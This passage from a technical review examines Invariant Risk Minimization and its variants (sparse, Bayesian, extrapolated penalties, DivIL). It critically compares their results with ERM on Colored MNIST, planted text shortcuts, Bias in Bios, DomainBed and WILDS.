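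Zhou and colleagues report that sparse IRM outperformed both ordinary IRM and the pruning method by up to 40% in test accuracy on versions of Colored MNIST with two or ten classes. The largest gain they report over the best existing methods across all their datasets is 29%. They also gave a proof that, for a linear model, sparse IRM can select the invariant features when the number of examples per environment exceeds a constant plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, a later paper by Du and Banerjee, presents what they call the first correct finite-sample analysis of the same formulation, which implies that the original proof has an error.

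### Changing the penalty

Bayesian IRM, the method that Lin and colleagues proposed, replaces the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers. Given the features that the network extracts, it estimates the posterior distribution of the classifier twice, once from each environment's own data, $q_e$, and once from the pooled data, $q$. The penalty for environment $e$ is

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q_e}\big[\ln p(D_e\mid w)\big]-\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\big[\ln p(D_e\mid w)\big],$$

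where $D_e$ is the environment's data. It measures how much better classifiers tailored to the environment explain its data than shared ones do. If the features are invariant, both posteriors converge to the same distribution as the data grows, and the penalty goes to zero.

A single classifier may fit a small sample perfectly by chance, whereas a posterior also includes the other classifiers that remain plausible. Lin and colleagues approximate both posteriors with Gaussians and draw classifiers from them. They use the same random numbers for both draws so that most of the sampling noise cancels when one term is subtracted from the other.

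Bayesian IRM averages over the classifier but not over the feature extractor. If the extractor memorised the training images and output their labels, the classifier posteriors would be nearly the same in every environment and the penalty would vanish again. Bayesian IRM should therefore delay this problem more than it removes it.

The extrapolated penalty of Yoshida and Slavakis addresses environments that are too similar. Let $J_e$ be the average squared gradient of the individual examples in environment $e$. One version of their penalty is

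$$(1-\alpha E)\max_eJ_e+\alpha\sum_eJ_e,$$

where $E$ is the number of environments and $\alpha$ can be negative. With two environments and $\alpha=-1$, it equals twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller. Values of 0.2 and 0.3 then give 0.4, as if there were a third environment that continued the trend. A second version adds the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum.

They tested both on the regression problem from the original IRM paper, with five invariant and five spurious inputs. A parameter that sets the noise was 0.2 in one environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. The error below is the mean squared distance of the invariant inputs' coefficients from their true value of 1:

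| Noise parameters | IRMv1 | Variance version | Maximum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The maximum version helps considerably in the middle case. In the last case, setting all the coefficients to zero would give an error of 1, so none of the methods recovered the invariant relationship. Because the model has only ten parameters, this experiment tests the effect of limited diversity rather than interpolation.

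Extrapolation cannot help a network that fits every training example exactly. With square loss, each fitted example has zero gradient, so every $J_e$ is zero, as are their maximum and variance. The benefit of extrapolation must therefore come earlier in training. In the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, the ordinary IRMv1 penalty approached zero, while networks trained with the new penalties kept higher values and did better on the test set.

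Yoshida and Slavakis also compared these methods with ERM on a larger network, ResNet-18. The first two datasets are coloured digits and coloured pictures of clothing. PACS mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Digits | Clothing | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
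| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| IRMv1, variance version | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| IRMv1, maximum version | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM, variance version | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

On the coloured sets, all the IRM methods beat ERM by more than 30 points. Better tuning of ERM would probably not close this gap, because ERM uses the colour even with unlimited data. The remedies improve on IRMv1 by at most about four points.

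On PACS, none of the methods beats ERM. On VLCS, the largest gain is 1.3 points, about the size of the standard deviation between runs (1.1). These results therefore do not establish a gain over a well-tuned ERM on either dataset. Yoshida and Slavakis report higher average accuracy for their variance version across the four datasets, but almost all of its lead over ERM comes from the coloured sets.

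### Over-invariance

A penalty that remains active can also discard useful invariant features. Wang and colleagues call this over-invariance in the DivIL paper, and define it as a model keeping only some of the invariant features, which predict the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment. For example, a model might recognise cows only by their horns because all the cows in its few training environments have them.

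Sampling noise makes IRM more likely to drop a weak invariant feature. The feature's estimated relationship to the label varies slightly between samples from different environments, and if $\lambda$ is large, the resulting penalty may exceed the reduction in risk from using the feature. The zero predictor in Kamath and colleagues' example is the extreme case, because it uses no features at all.

Wang and colleagues looked for over-invariance in a synthetic problem with eight invariant inputs. All had the same average for a given label, but their standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 5. To measure how strongly a trained network used a group of inputs, they set all the others to zero and recorded the size of the network's internal representation. IRMv1 and REx used some groups of invariant inputs much more than others. This selectivity is not necessarily harmful, because one input with a standard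 deviation of 0.1 is enough to classify practically every example in both training and test, so a network loses little by neglecting the rest. A network trained by ERM might also be just as selective.

Their Colored MNIST results are more informative. When the test images were grey, so that colour could neither help nor mislead, ERM's accuracy was 70.7% and IRM's was 66.7%. The IRM network seems to have extracted less information from the digits, although its accuracy varied by 2.3 percentage points between runs.

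The proposed remedy, DivIL, adds a contrastive loss to any invariance method. It makes two randomly altered versions of each example and trains the network to give them similar representations, while keeping those of different examples apart. (The published formula is missing a minus sign, so minimising it as written would do the reverse.) To separate examples, the network has to retain details that the invariance penalty might otherwise remove. DivIL also sets a fixed share of the representation to zero when computing this loss, to discourage reliance on a few shortcuts.

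On Colored MNIST, the gains were small. DivIL raised IRM's test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% and REx's from 67.1% to 67.5%, both within the variation between runs. A larger gain appeared in a language task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on one collection of sentence pairs and tested it on two parts of another:

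| Test data | ERM | IRM | DivIL | DivIL without the invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 77.7% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| New, matched genres | 54.4% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| New, mismatched genres | 54.7% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.1% |

More than half of DivIL's lead over ERM on the mismatched genres remained when the invariance loss was removed. The contrastive loss therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the proper comparison for the invariance loss is ERM with the same contrastive loss. DivIL's gain over that baseline is 2.1 points on the mismatched genres and 1.0 on the matched ones. Wang and colleagues also reported the best of several combinations of weights for DivIL, which may overstate its performance.

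The pattern was similar on eight graph datasets, six of them from drug discovery. IRM scored below ERM on seven of the eight, and DivIL scored above ERM on all eight. But here DivIL used CIGA, an invariance method designed for graphs, in place of IRMv1. CIGA alone beat ERM on seven of the datasets, and adding the contrastive loss improved its scores by 0.4 to 4.9 points.

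## Controlled experiments with known spurious features

A researcher who plants a spurious feature in a dataset knows how well it predicts the label, can reverse that relationship at test time, and can measure how much a model relied on the feature. This is rarely possible with natural data, because nobody knows in advance which relationships won't hold in new environments. But the researcher also builds the training environments, and usually makes them differ almost only in the spurious feature. These experiments can therefore show whether IRM works when its assumptions roughly hold, but they provide little evidence on how often real hospitals or cameras differ in this way.

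### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues tested their sample-size theory on four versions of Colored MNIST. Each has two training environments and a test environment that reverses the role of colour. The versions differ in how an image gets its colour:

- **Covariate shift:** The colour is random, but an image is more likely to enter the dataset if its colour matches its label. The match rate is 90% and 80% in training and 10% in the test. The labels have no noise.
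- **Anti-causal:** This is the original version, in which colour depends on the noisy label.
- **Confounded:** The colour depends on whether the label was one of the 25% that were flipped, so a hidden variable influences both colour and label.
- **Hybrid:** Each image follows the anti-causal rule with a probability of 80% and the confounded rule otherwise.

The table gives the test error in per cent, with ERM first and IRM second, averaged over ten runs:

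| Training images | Covariate shift | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

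Under covariate shift, both methods learn to ignore the colour as the sample size grows, and neither is consistently ahead. ERM's lead of 1.5 points at 60,000 images is about twice its standard error. In the other three versions, ERM remains worse than chance at every sample size, as the theory predicts.

IRM does better only when it has a lot of data. In the anti-causal version, the methods perform equally well with 5,000 training images but differ by 39 points with 60,000. The training schedule may explain part of this pattern. The large penalty took effect only after 190 steps of 512 images each, which is less than two passes through 60,000 images but nearly 100 passes through 1,000. On the smallest training sets, the network may have memorised the images before the penalty could influence it.

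IRM's error in the confounded version is still 44.9% at 60,000 images, only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounding is harder to overcome and may need more samples. With unlimited data, however, this version is the same problem as the anti-causal one. A bit that equals the colour for digits below 5 and the opposite colour for the rest agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% in the test, exactly as the colour does in the anti-causal version. An ideal ERM predictor would therefore be wrong 90% of the time in both tests, and an ideal invariant one 25%. The difference in the results must come from how networks learn from limited data. In the confounded version, colour alone carries almost no information about the label, so a network has to combine it with the digit to exploit it.

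Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight using validation data from the training environments. This method normally favours a model that uses colour, but they allowed no weight below 10,000, so validation could not select a weak penalty.

### Regressions with ten inputs

The same paper includes four linear regressions with ten inputs and two training environments, in which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 2. The error is the squared distance between the learned coefficients and those of the optimal invariant predictor, again with ERM first:

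| Type of shift | 50 samples | 500 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.018 / 0.035 |
| Confounded | 1.48 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Anti-causal | 1.57 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.54 |
| Hybrid | 1.81 / 1.13 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.58 |

Under confounding, IRM has a large advantage over ERM at 50 samples and none at 2,000. Ahuja and colleagues explain that ERM's bias is very small in this set-up. This explains why the methods perform equally well at 2,000 samples, but not why IRM does better at 50. ERM's error at 2,000 samples is only 0.07, so removing its bias could explain little of the 0.89 gap at 50. IRM's penalty may have acted as an ordinary regulariser, which reduces the effect of noise in small samples.

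Ahuja and colleagues see no clear winner between ERM and IRM under covariate shift, but in their results ERM's error is about half of IRM's at the larger sample sizes (1,500 and 2,000). Both errors are small, so using IRM unnecessarily adds little error.

In the anti-causal regression, IRM improves on ERM but doesn't approach the target. Its error is 0.53 at 1,000 samples and 0.54 at 2,000, so doubling the data didn't help. The theorem behind IRM's guarantee would require at least 20 environments for ten inputs, and this experiment had two. With two environments, the scalar version of IRM imposes only two equations on ten coefficients, so many wrong predictors satisfy both. The penalty was also weak, because its weight, selected by validation, was at most 0.1 and could be zero.

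### Networks on the two-bit failure

Kamath and colleagues tested whether the failure in their two-bit counterexample also occurs in neural networks. They trained a small network on coloured digits 100 times per method, with square loss and random training settings. The random settings avoided an imbalance in the original Colored MNIST experiment, where Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by their performance on the test environment but ERM's arbitrarily.

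With the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the IRMv1 run with the best training objective did notably worse at test time than a predictor that always outputs 0. Kamath and colleagues then used the noise levels of the counterexample, where the digit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time and the colour does so 20% or 25% of the time. IRMv1's advantage disappeared, and the best training runs of both methods did about as well as always predicting 0.

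The theory for unlimited data predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM here, but the two performed equally in this experiment. IRMv1's failure became clearer when the network received the greyscale image and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem. A network that has to extract both from the same pixels makes additional errors, which can hide the difference between the two objectives.

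### Collapse and sensitivity to scale

A heavy penalty can make a network predict the same thing for every input. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an informal replication of the Colored MNIST experiment, reports this as its most common failure. Accuracy then stays at 50% in every environment, and the network cannot recover. The replication reached more than 60% test accuracy, but only after much tuning, and the result varied with the random seed.

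The same collapse seems to have occurred in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which reports losses on two versions of Colored MNIST. IRMv1 with the usual penalty had a training and test loss of 0.69 on both versions, which is the loss from giving each class a probability of one half (ln 2). ERM's test losses were 1.44 and 0.73, so this constant prediction beat ERM on both versions. A lower test loss than ERM's is therefore weak evidence that IRM has found the invariant feature, and experiments also need a constant predictor as a baseline. Optimising IRMv1 with an augmented Lagrangian method instead reduced the test loss on the second version to 0.47, compared with 0.24 for an oracle model.

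Whether IRM beats ERM can also depend on the size of the true coefficients. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, used a standard regression test in which $Z_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ causes a spurious feature $Z_2$. Earlier studies had often set the correct predictor's coefficients to 1, but Xiao and Madhyastha drew the weights of both links from a Gaussian with mean zero and a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. They ran four variants, with and without a confounder and with two noise patterns. IRM beat ERM in all four at the larger scale and lost in all four at the smaller one.

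They suggest that IRM does worse when the correct coefficients are far from the fixed classifier value of 1. But $\Phi$ can have coefficients of any size, so IRM can still represent the right answer with a fixed classifier. A simpler explanation is that ERM had less bias for IRM to remove. In a one-dimensional version with noise of variance 1, a link of strength $a$ from $Y$ to $Z_2$ gives ERM a spurious coefficient of $a/(1+a^2)$, which is 0.31 for $a=0.35$ and 0.10 for $a=0.1$.

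The penalty weight $\lambda$ may also have contributed. For square loss, multiplying both the target and the prediction by $c$ multiplies the risk by $c^2$ but the penalty by $c^4$, so the same $\lambda$ has a different effect at each scale. Xiao and Madhyastha do not say how they chose $\lambda$. They report that at the larger scale about 70% of the correct coefficients lie between 0.5 and 1.5, which is impossible for a Gaussian with mean zero. The experiment shows that a benchmark with all coefficients set to 1 can be misleading, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

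### How much the environments have to differ

Zheng and Teng's Colored MNIST runs changed the gap between environments and the colour's average reliability at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) varied only the gap. The colour disagreed with the label 20% of the time on average, so in training it always predicted the label better than the digit did, given the 25% label noise.

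IRMv1 did better than ERM on the reversed test set whenever the two environments differed. Its accuracy exceeded 50% once the gap reached five percentage points, and with wider gaps it approached the 70.6% of a model trained on greyscale images. Because the average was fixed, this improvement must have come from the difference between environments.

In a second experiment, Choe and colleagues also varied the digit's reliability between environments. The colour's error rate was 20% in one environment and 10% in the other, and they gradually moved the two label-noise rates apart while keeping their average at 25%. With a five-point difference in label noise, IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.2% with no difference, although the exact constraint would reject the digit in such data. When the difference reached ten points, the same as for colour, accuracy was close to 50%. At larger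 differences, IRMv1 relied increasingly on colour, as ERM does.

IRMv1 favours whichever feature varies less across the training environments. It therefore tolerates small violations of invariance, but it favours the invariant feature only if that feature is the more stable of the two in the training data. If a hospital's scanners vary more than its spurious markers do, the penalty favours the markers.

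Choe and colleagues also built a text version from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark, then reversed the pattern in the test. The model averaged word vectors and ignored word order. On the reversed test, ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 scored 61.4%. A model trained with the same label noise but without the planted cue scored 61.5%, and always guessing the more common class would have scored 52.2%. On new sentences from the two training environments, IRMv1 scored 13.5 and 19.7 points lower than ERM. Each test set had only about 290 sentences, so differences of two or three points mean little, but these gaps are much larger.

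### Planted shortcuts in text

The most extensive controlled comparison on text is the 2026 study by Grunenwald and colleagues. They used three datasets: Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics (AG News), and film descriptions labelled thriller or romance (IMDB Genres). In each dataset, they created a spurious cue in three ways.

The label-generated cue was a meaningless word inserted before common words such as "the" throughout the text. In the book reviews, the word was "moon" or "sun", and it matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. In training, 20% of the labels were also flipped so that the cue could compete with the real content.

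For **confounding**, a hidden variable sometimes overwrote the label, and a noisy copy of that variable determined the inserted word. The copy was wrong 1% and 10% of the time in training and always wrong at test time.

For **selection bias**, they chose which texts to keep, without inserting anything, so that helpful book reviews usually had high star ratings, for example, and romances usually had long descriptions. The pattern held for 70% and 90% of the training texts and none of the test texts.

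The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Cue | Dataset | ERM, familiar conditions | IRM, familiar conditions | ERM, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
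| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points of accuracy when the cue reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it did not. In a mixture of the two conditions, IRM would therefore have the higher average accuracy if more than 4% of texts had the reversed cue in the most favourable row, or more than 36% in the least favourable.

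#### Why overfitting was not a problem

Both methods used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. Grunenwald and colleagues kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear layer on top. For a two-class task, the layer has 768 weights, while the training set has at least 70,000 texts before any selection. The layer cannot memorise that many noisy labels, so the invariance penalty does not vanish as it does in large networks. Grunenwald and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the objective, and they list fully trained language models as future work.

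The sample size also helps to explain how IRM could exploit small differences between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues widened the gap in the cue's reliability while keeping its average fixed. Even a small gap often led IRM to start discarding the cue, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap grew. (The stated range for confounding goes up to a gap of 0.18 around an error rate of 0.05, which would need a negative probability.)

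With 40,000 texts per environment and a cue that is right 85% of the time, sampling noise in the difference in the cue's accuracy between environments is about 0.25 percentage points, so a two-point gap stands out. With 500 texts per environment, the noise would be about 2.3 points and would hide the same gap. The result therefore doesn't carry over to small datasets whose environments differ only slightly.

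#### Label noise and selection

IRM's advantage under selection bias is consistent with its tie with ERM on the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, because selection amounts to covariate shift only when the input determines the label. A digit's shape almost determines its label, but the words of a review do not determine whether readers found it helpful, and a linear layer on frozen features can capture only part of what the words convey.

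In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues report results with different amounts of label noise. Under selection bias with no added noise, IRM's gains over ERM were 8 points on AG News, 16 on Amazon and 17 on IMDB. With 20% noise, they were 38, 40 and 48 points. The gains grew mostly because ERM's accuracy dropped. On AG News, it fell from 75% to 42%, while IRM's fell only from 83% to 80%. Noise weakens the real signal, so ERM relies more on the cue. The 49-point gain on IMDB in the main table is much closer to the noisy result than to the clean one, which suggests that this row included label noise.

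IRM did worse than ERM on one task, AG News with a label-generated cue and no label noise. On the reversed test, IRM scored 73.3% with the study's standard penalty weight of 100, while ERM scored 80.7%. The topic of a news article is easy to recognise from its words, so ERM could gain little from the cue, and the penalty mainly removed useful information.

#### Choice of penalty and the confounding results

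Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ by comparing accuracy on reversed test data, which a practitioner would not have. This choice probably had little effect on the results for label-generated and selection cues, because every penalty weight they tried, from 50 to 125, beat ERM in 23 of their 24 combinations of dataset, cue and noise level.

The confounding results are less reliable because the paper's two tables conflict. In the main table, IRM beats ERM on all three datasets, but in the appendix table, ERM beats IRM under confounding for every dataset, noise level and penalty weight. On AG News with 20% noise, for example, the main table gives 24.4% for ERM and 69.9% for IRM, whereas the appendix gives 81.4% and 77.0%. The appendix text nevertheless states that all the IRM variants consistently outperform ERM. Either one table is wrong or the two describe different tests, so the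 claim that IRM handles confounded text remains uncertain.

The confounding set-up also favoured IRM, because the hidden variable's effect on the label stayed fixed across environments and only the accuracy of the variable's copy changed. Grunenwald and colleagues note that if that effect varied too, there would be no stable relationship for IRM to find.

Class proportions were also equal and constant, which matters for anti-causal tasks such as IMDB Genres, where the genre shapes the description. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in romances as in thrillers. A description containing it has an 80% probability of being a romance if the genres are equally frequent, but only 50% if one film in five is a romance. IRM would treat the phrase as unstable because the best prediction changes, even though people write about each genre in the same way.

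### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues ran two further experiments using cues with more meaning than an inserted "moon". In the first, they trained models to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, using Bias in Bios, a set of about 397,000 short biographies. The cue was gender, which a model can infer from names and pronouns. Gender and profession are associated in reality, but Grunenwald and colleagues controlled the strength of the association by resampling. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender more common in their profession, while in the test data none did. They also flipped 25% of the training labels.

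IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8%. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (from 58.4% to 85.3%), mainly because ERM relied more on gender when the professions were hard to tell apart. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM only raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2 across three runs.

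ERM can perform fairly well when the cue competes less strongly. In a single run with six professions, it scored 70.6% on the reversed test, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. Grunenwald and colleagues report no IRM result for this task.

The second experiment, ActorCorr, replaced actors' names in 5% of the film reviews used for training. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment in all the altered reviews in one environment and 85% in the other. Each test review appeared in its original form, with the matching actor, and with the misleading one. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

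| Method | Original review | Matching actor | Misleading actor | All tests pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 | 73.9 |
| IRM, $\lambda=100$ | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 | 70.4 |

With $\lambda=100$, IRM was less accurate than ERM on average over the three conditions, but almost ten points more accurate when the actor was misleading, which is the worst case that IRM aims to improve. The average counts matching actors as often as misleading ones, so ERM's gains from the cue offset much of its losses. A weaker penalty of $\lambda=10$ gave an average accuracy of 74.5%, slightly above ERM's but within the variation between runs, and removed less than half of the reliance on actors.

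The strongest penalty didn't eliminate the effect of the actors' names either. At $\lambda=100$, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. These changes partly cancel, so average accuracy fell by only 4.9 points. Grunenwald and colleagues think the cause may be the pretrained model's existing associations with each actor. If so, a single penalty weight can overcorrect for one name while undercorrecting for the other.

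The best weight also changed with the frequency of the cue. When names appeared in 5% of reviews, $\lambda=50$ scored 0.7 points below ERM in pooled accuracy, but when they appeared in 25%, it scored 1.1 points above. Across the study, the weights ranged from 10, for the best pooled result with actors' names in 5% of reviews, to 1,000, for the biographies. On the actor task, only a test set with known cues showed which weights reduced reliance on the names and which merely reduced accuracy.

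## Benchmarks with naturally collected environments

Natural environments such as hospitals, cameras and collections of drawings differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows beforehand which features have a stable relationship with the label. Benchmarks built from such sources come closer to the conditions IRM was designed for, but their results are harder to explain. On most of them, IRM does about as well as carefully tuned ERM, or slightly worse.

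### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shaped the debate more than any other comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had co-written the original IRM paper a year earlier. Their test suite, DomainBed, holds out one environment at a time, trains on the others and averages the accuracy over the held-out environments. Besides PACS and VLCS, it contains Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (animals at four camera-trap locations), DomainNet (a larger collection in six styles), Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles).

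Earlier studies had used different networks and tuning practices, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested each of nine methods with 20 randomly drawn sets of training settings for every dataset and test environment, and fine-tuned the same large network, ResNet-50, on all the natural images. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The standard errors below therefore include chance variation in the search for good settings.

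They compared three rules for choosing the settings:

- **Training validation** takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out** leaves out each training environment in turn, picks the settings that do best on the omitted ones, and retrains on all of them.
- **Test validation** takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

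The test accuracies, in per cent, are given with ERM first and IRM second:

| Dataset | Training validation | Leave-one-out | Test validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 / 51.8 ± 0.1 | 34.2 ± 1.2 / 36.3 ± 0.4 | 58.5 ± 0.3 / 70.2 ± 0.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 / 97.9 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 / 97.7 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.1 / 97.9 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 / 78.1 ± 0.0 | 76.8 ± 1.0 / 77.2 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.3 / 77.1 ± 0.2 |
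| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 / 84.4 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 0.6 / 82.9 ± 0.6 | 87.1 ± 0.3 / 84.6 ± 0.5 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 / 66.6 ± 1.0 | 67.3 ± 0.3 / 66.7 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 0.5 / 67.2 ± 0.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 / 47.9 ± 0.7 | 46.2 ± 0.2 / 44.0 ± 0.7 | 52.7 ± 0.2 / 50.9 ± 0.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 / 35.7 ± 1.9 | 40.8 ± 0.2 / 35.3 ± 1.5 | 41.6 ± 0.1 / 36.0 ± 1.6 |
| Average | 67.0 / 66.0 | 63.8 / 62.9 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

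No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. With training validation, IRM's average was one point below ERM's, and DomainNet accounts for more than four-fifths of that gap. On each of the other six datasets, the two methods differed by at most 1.3 points.

IRM's DomainNet result is probably due more to the hyperparameter search than to the objective. Since $\lambda=0$ gives ERM, an exhaustive search that selected settings by test accuracy would never leave IRM 5.6 points below ERM. The twenty trials evidently did not include a good enough combination of settings. Giving both methods the same number of trials also slightly favours ERM, because IRM has at least one more setting to tune.

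ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained it well. It beat the best published results they could find on four datasets, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that the larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation were responsible. The augmentation consisted of random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. They describe it as a way of removing features, so it may have taught every method to ignore some cues that vary between environments. They did not augment the digit datasets, where they already knew which feature was spurious.

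### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

IRM has a large lead on Colored MNIST only when models are selected by test validation. Training validation selects from the same 20 models, so the search had produced IRM models that mostly ignored colour, but training validation did not select them.

On held-back training data in the two-bit problem, predicting from colour is 85% accurate and predicting from the digit is 75% accurate, so choosing $\lambda$ by this accuracy gives a value too small to have an effect. Leave-one-out validation doesn't help when there are only two training environments, because ERM's solution already has zero gradient in the one that remains, and every $\lambda$ gives the same model. Colour also predicts the label better than the digit does in the omitted environment.

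One could instead measure the invariance penalty on held-out data, but one would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller penalty, which is the same problem as choosing $\lambda$. The first Colored MNIST result avoided this problem because Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose IRM's hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters, since every selection rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data.

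Knowing the spurious feature makes model selection easier, but not reliable. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested correction methods other than IRM on Follicles, a medical-looking dataset. With true labels for the spurious feature, the model with the best validation score generalised best. However, models with similar validation scores had noticeably different test scores, and some did worse than the uncorrected model. When an automatic tool estimated the labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

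### What an average over environments hides

The Colored MNIST score of 52% is close to what an ideal ERM predictor would average across DomainBed's three environments, so it doesn't indicate guessing. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in these environments, and DomainBed holds out each in turn. If the 10% environment is held out, an ideal ERM predictor predicts from colour and scores 10%. If either of the others is held out, colour agrees with the label about half the time in the pooled training data, so ERM predicts from the digit and scores 75%. The average of the three scores is 53.3%. An invariant predictor would score 75% each time.

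ERM therefore has no problem in two of the three tests and fails badly in the third. The worst case matters most for IRM, but it makes up only a third of the average.

The choice of environments can remove the failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports Colored MNIST tests with a fourth environment. The worst accuracy of the methods tested stayed far below their median accuracy when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in that environment, but was close to it when colour agreed only 20% of the time. The two-bit problem shows the same pattern. If colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the training environments, its average reliability is 80%, higher than the digit's 75%, so ERM fails when colour reverses. Replacing the 70% environment with a 20% one lowers colour's average to 63%, and ERM relies on the digit instead.

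### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted whether some of their own datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for *WILDS* from applications where the problem does arise, such as finding tumours in slides from a new hospital. They worked with specialists in each field and kept only datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy under the shift, so WILDS is a selection of cases that are hard for ERM. They left out several natural shifts that did not meet this criterion, including new locations in driving scenes and new reviewers on Yelp.

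The loss of accuracy remained with all the existing methods tested, including IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues summarise the result as showing no consistent advantage for IRM over standard training.

WILDS also has far more environments than DomainBed in most cases, but many of them are small:

| Task | Environments | Examples | Examples per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | 91,191 |
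| Animals in photographs | 323 cameras | 203,029 | 629 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 2,586 users | 539,502 | 209 |
| Code completion | 8,421 repositories | 150,000 | 18 |
| Properties of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 437,929 | 3.6 |

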